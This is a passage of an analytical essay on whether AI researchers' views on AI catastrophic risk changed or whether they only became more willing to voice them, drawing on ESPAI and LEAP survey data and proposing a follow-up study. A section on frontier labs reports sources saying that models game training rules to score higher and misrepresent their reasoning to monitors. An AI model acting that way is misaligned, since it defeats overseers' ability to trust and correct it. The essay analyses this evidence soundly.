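ChatGPT, the two open letters of 2023 and months of news coverage all came between the second and third rounds of ESPAI. Yet the median probability that researchers anonymously gave to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. These probabilities should have risen if the events had convinced many researchers that AI was more dangerous. Changes to the questionnaire may explain some of the fall, but the results would fit a general change of mind only if those changes had hidden a substantial rise.

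If less worried people had joined the field, they could have hidden growing worry among established researchers. But the most experienced respondents in 2023 were, if anything, somewhat less worried than the rest, and fourteen months is a short time for the field's membership to change. A greater willingness to speak explains the public warnings in this period better than a general rise in belief does.

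The period from 2016 to 2022 is harder to interpret. Privately stated support for giving safety research more priority rose from 49% to 68% before most of the public warnings. Kuran's theory allows for this order, because it holds that private opinion can shift unnoticed until a small push makes people speak. But the mix of researchers had also changed a great deal.

In 2016, AI Impacts invited the two conferences' 1,634 authors. By the 2022 round, the conferences had about 8,500 authors, half of whom received invitations. Even if all 1,634 had still been publishing there, they would have made up only 19% of the authors. If none of them had changed their minds, so that 49% still wanted more priority for safety research, and about 72% of the newcomers wanted it too, overall support would have reached 68%. The rise could therefore have come entirely from new people, many of whom may have heard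 about AI safety as students.

### Hinton, Bengio and later warnings

Some individuals did change their minds. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, told The New Yorker in 2015 that he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070. In May 2023, when he left Google, he told The New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. He soon revised his estimate to 5 to 20 years, though without much confidence.

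Hinton's reason was partly that thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn something different and share it almost immediately, whereas people have to teach one another slowly. The performance of recent language models also impressed him. The 2015 interview is important evidence because it doesn't depend on his memory, and people often misremember what they used to think.

Hinton also said he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. His public warning in May 2023 therefore followed both a change in his views and a change in his freedom to express them. A count of public warnings would include it, but couldn't show how much each change contributed.

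Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, described a similar change in an August 2023 essay. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or longer, but after trying ChatGPT in the months following its release, he came to think 5 to 20 years was plausible. He also wrote about how hard it is for researchers to accept that work they have devoted their lives to might be harmful. This suggests that people can know an argument for years but avoid taking it seriously, in which case they have no hidden belief to reveal.

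Hinton's and Bengio's accounts don't establish how common such changes were. Yann LeCun, the third winner of that Turing Award, used the same chatbots and continued to dismiss the danger. Researchers who become less worried also have little reason to announce it, so the known changes of mind are mostly toward more concern. If 5% of researchers had raised their estimates from 1% to 20% in 2023, the field's mean would have risen by only about one percentage point. Small drops among everyone else could have outweighed that rise, so the mean could have fallen even if both accounts are accurate.

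The warnings of September 2026 are less clearly changes of mind. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who put the chance of extinction above 10%, was the lead author of a 2019 paper on how AI systems might develop goals that their makers did not intend, so he had clearly taken such dangers seriously for years. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" (quoted in Shendruk, 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*), which tells us that he was sincere but not that his belief was new. Shendruk objects that no data support figures like his, but such a figure could still help to detect a change of mind if the same person had answered the same question a few years before.

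Paul Christiano's warning that month does reflect a change in his view, since Chivers reports that he "now" sees the risk as meaningful. But he was already writing about AI safety in 2016, so he may have changed his mind mostly about how soon the danger will come, and less about whether it is real.

Jacob Coxon gave the best testimony that people hold back. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", while he hears the same people express fear in private. If he is right, preference falsification was still happening in 2026 and the public warnings understated how alarmed people were. But this is one person's account of those conversations, and worried people may be more likely to confide in a colleague who is worried too.

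### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A panel can show changes of mind without relying on fame or memory. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, in June 2025 and plans to survey its members every month through 2028. At launch it had 339 experts:

| Background | Experts |
|---|---|
| AI policy and think tanks | 119 |
| Computer science | 76 |
| AI industry | 76 |
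| Economics | 68 |

LEAP also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the institute weights to match the US population. Members explain their forecasts in writing, so researchers can see why people changed their minds as well as whether they did. The institute chose many of the experts for their standing in their field, so the expert group doesn't represent the conference authors that ESPAI surveys. Only 20 of the experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

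In its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP for the first time repeated a question from its first wave. The question asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, although the title of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* suggests it was about dates. The answers used a ten-level scale, where level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity.

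| Mean expected level, same people | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The averages changed little, but many individuals changed their forecasts. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both waves, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. The comparison leaves out about a third of the original experts and superforecasters, whose forecasts might have changed differently.

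The result shows that over nine months experts came to expect a bigger effect from AI, but not that they became more afraid of it, because a very large effect could be good or bad. In the same wave, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. LEAP also asked when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. The experts' median answer was an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, 2050 as the most likely midpoint. The institute gave no earlier answers to this question, so despite the title, these answers aren't evidence that timelines had changed.

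### What the panel expects from a catastrophe

LEAP asked about catastrophic risk in its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Experts estimated the risk separately for a world where AI remains a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it can by then match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

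| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe by | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures don't include an overall estimate, which depends on how likely each expert thinks rapid progress is. For example, a panellist might consider only two scenarios, and put the risk by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. If she thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, her overall estimate is 3.6%. If she raises that chance to 50% after seeing new models, her overall estimate rises to 6%, even though her estimate for each scenario hasn't changed. Asking about each scenario separately can therefore show whether people have become more worried about AI itself or only expect faster progress.

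The institute had asked a very similar question in its 2022 forecasting tournament. The AI experts there gave a median of 12% by 2100, higher than LEAP's experts gave even for rapid progress. The difference could easily come from who took part, rather than from experts becoming less worried in four years. Only about 30 AI experts answered the tournament's question, and 42% of the tournament's experts had been to effective altruism meetups, where the dangers of AI are a common subject.

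LEAP also asked about a much smaller disaster, a single event by the end of 2050 in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median estimate of its probability was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The public was the least alarmed group on this question, perhaps because it generally expects slower progress in AI than experts do. The forecasters mostly had cyberattacks and failures of critical infrastructure in mind, so the 62% is not an estimate of existential risk.

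### Whether anyone has asked about risk twice

LEAP's risk questions can measure a change in belief only once the panel answers them again. The institute's reports on the eighth and ninth waves include no earlier answers about catastrophe from the same members, so the 2% and 10% are a baseline.

Researchers have come closer to measuring changes in individuals' beliefs by resurveying ESPAI's original respondents. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes how a team wrote in 2019 to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. 84 replied, and the team could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. The team asked them the same question about the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence, including the chance of an extremely bad outcome. But it combined their answers with those of a new sample, because the two groups' overall optimism did not differ significantly. It published a median chance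 of 2% for the combined group and no figure for how individuals' answers had changed.

The team did publish the change for timelines. As a group, the 49 people gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2062 in the first survey and by 2076 three years later. Over the same period, the date from separate samples of the whole field moved only from 2058 to 2060. The 14-year shift was not statistically significant, so it may be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that these researchers came to see advanced AI as closer.

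AI Impacts contacted earlier respondents again in 2022, but its results page does not give separate figures for them. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, the same experts rated AI risks more than once, but all three rounds took place in late 2025, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Any revisions therefore show how the experts responded to one another's arguments within a single study, not how their views changed over the years.

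### Alarm inside the frontier labs

Frontier lab staff may have changed their minds more than other researchers since 2023. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models.

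"No longer" describes a change, and Mills's sources gave specific reasons for it. They said that models learn to get around safety rules when cheating earns a higher score in training, and that the most advanced models show less of their reasoning and sometimes misrepresent it to the people monitoring them. These are observations about new systems, whereas researchers had known the general arguments about AI risk for a decade. Because the sources were unnamed, they also had less reason than public signatories to tone down or exaggerate their views.

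But Mills spoke to people familiar with the debates and did not run a survey. Even if all of her "more than two dozen" sources worked at the two companies, they would be only about 0.3% of the roughly 9,500 employees. The claim that "many" employees agree rests on the sources' impressions of their colleagues, which pluralistic ignorance can distort in either direction. Worried people may overestimate how many share their view because they talk mostly to one another, or underestimate it because colleagues keep their own worries quiet.

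The report also covers whether models are safe to release, which is a different question from whether AI could cause extinction. An employee might oppose a release because criminals could use the model to break into banks. Several employees also feared that executives would put profits before safety. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down even if doing so hurt its own interests. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could delay its releases.

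Together, the report and September's resignations and named warnings make it more likely than not that alarm at the two companies really increased. Staff had new evidence, including the July break-in at Hugging Face, and some gave reasons that depended on that evidence. The size of the increase and the number of staff who share it are unknown.

None of this generalizes to AI researchers at large. Most of them have never used the unreleased models, so even if lab employees had good reason to change their minds, other researchers don't have the same evidence. Lab employees also chose to work at companies that expect AI to become extremely powerful, and they discuss its dangers with colleagues who made the same choice. They are a small share of the field, too. If they made up 5% of it and their average estimate rose from 10% to 30%, the field's average would rise by only one percentage point.

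The November survey reported by Sandle, in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, seems to cover a wider group. A single survey can't show that unease has spread, although Sandle presents this one as a sign that it is "no longer confined" to safety campaigners. Researchers could have given the same answers two years earlier if someone had asked.

### A study that could settle the matter

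AI Impacts, or a team with access to its records, could ask earlier ESPAI respondents the same questions again. A random half would answer anonymously. The team would tell the other half beforehand that it would publish their answers under their names. A new sample of current authors would also answer anonymously, to show how the field's membership had changed.

Suppose the returning respondents had given an extremely bad outcome a mean chance of 9% in 2023. The invented results below show how the study could distinguish between the explanations:

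| What is happening | Returning respondents, anonymous | Returning respondents, named | New authors, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers changed their minds | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| They hold back in public | 9% | 5% | 9% |
| They exaggerate in public | 9% | 15% | 9% |
| Newcomers are more worried | 9% | 9% | 15% |

The study wouldn't need a very large sample. If 24% of the 2,778 respondents from 2023 replied, the same share as in the 2019 follow-up, there would be about 670 people, or 335 each in the anonymous and named groups. If individual answers have a standard deviation of around 15 points, the margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about 2.3 points. That is small enough to detect the gaps in the table, but not a difference of one point.

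Refusals would be a bigger problem than sample size. If the most worried people refused to answer under their names, the named average would fall even if nobody answered falsely. The team should therefore offer the anonymous version to anyone who refuses the named one, and report those answers separately. It should also ask everyone to guess their colleagues' median answer. If most people guessed 1% when the actual median was 5%, that would be direct evidence of pluralistic ignorance.

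Frontier lab employees would need a separate sample, because a survey of conference authors would include too few of them. They may also doubt that their answers will stay anonymous. One solution is a list experiment, in which half of the employees see four unrelated statements and the other half see the same four plus "I think AI is more likely than not to cause human extinction". Each person reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% agree with the extra statement, but nobody can tell which ones.

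Comparing named and anonymous answers once would show whether researchers hold back now, but not whether they held back more in the past. To measure a change in willingness to speak, the team would have to repeat the comparison a few years later. It could ask people what they would have said publicly in 2016, but the subject has become respectable in the decade since, and their memories might have changed as a result.
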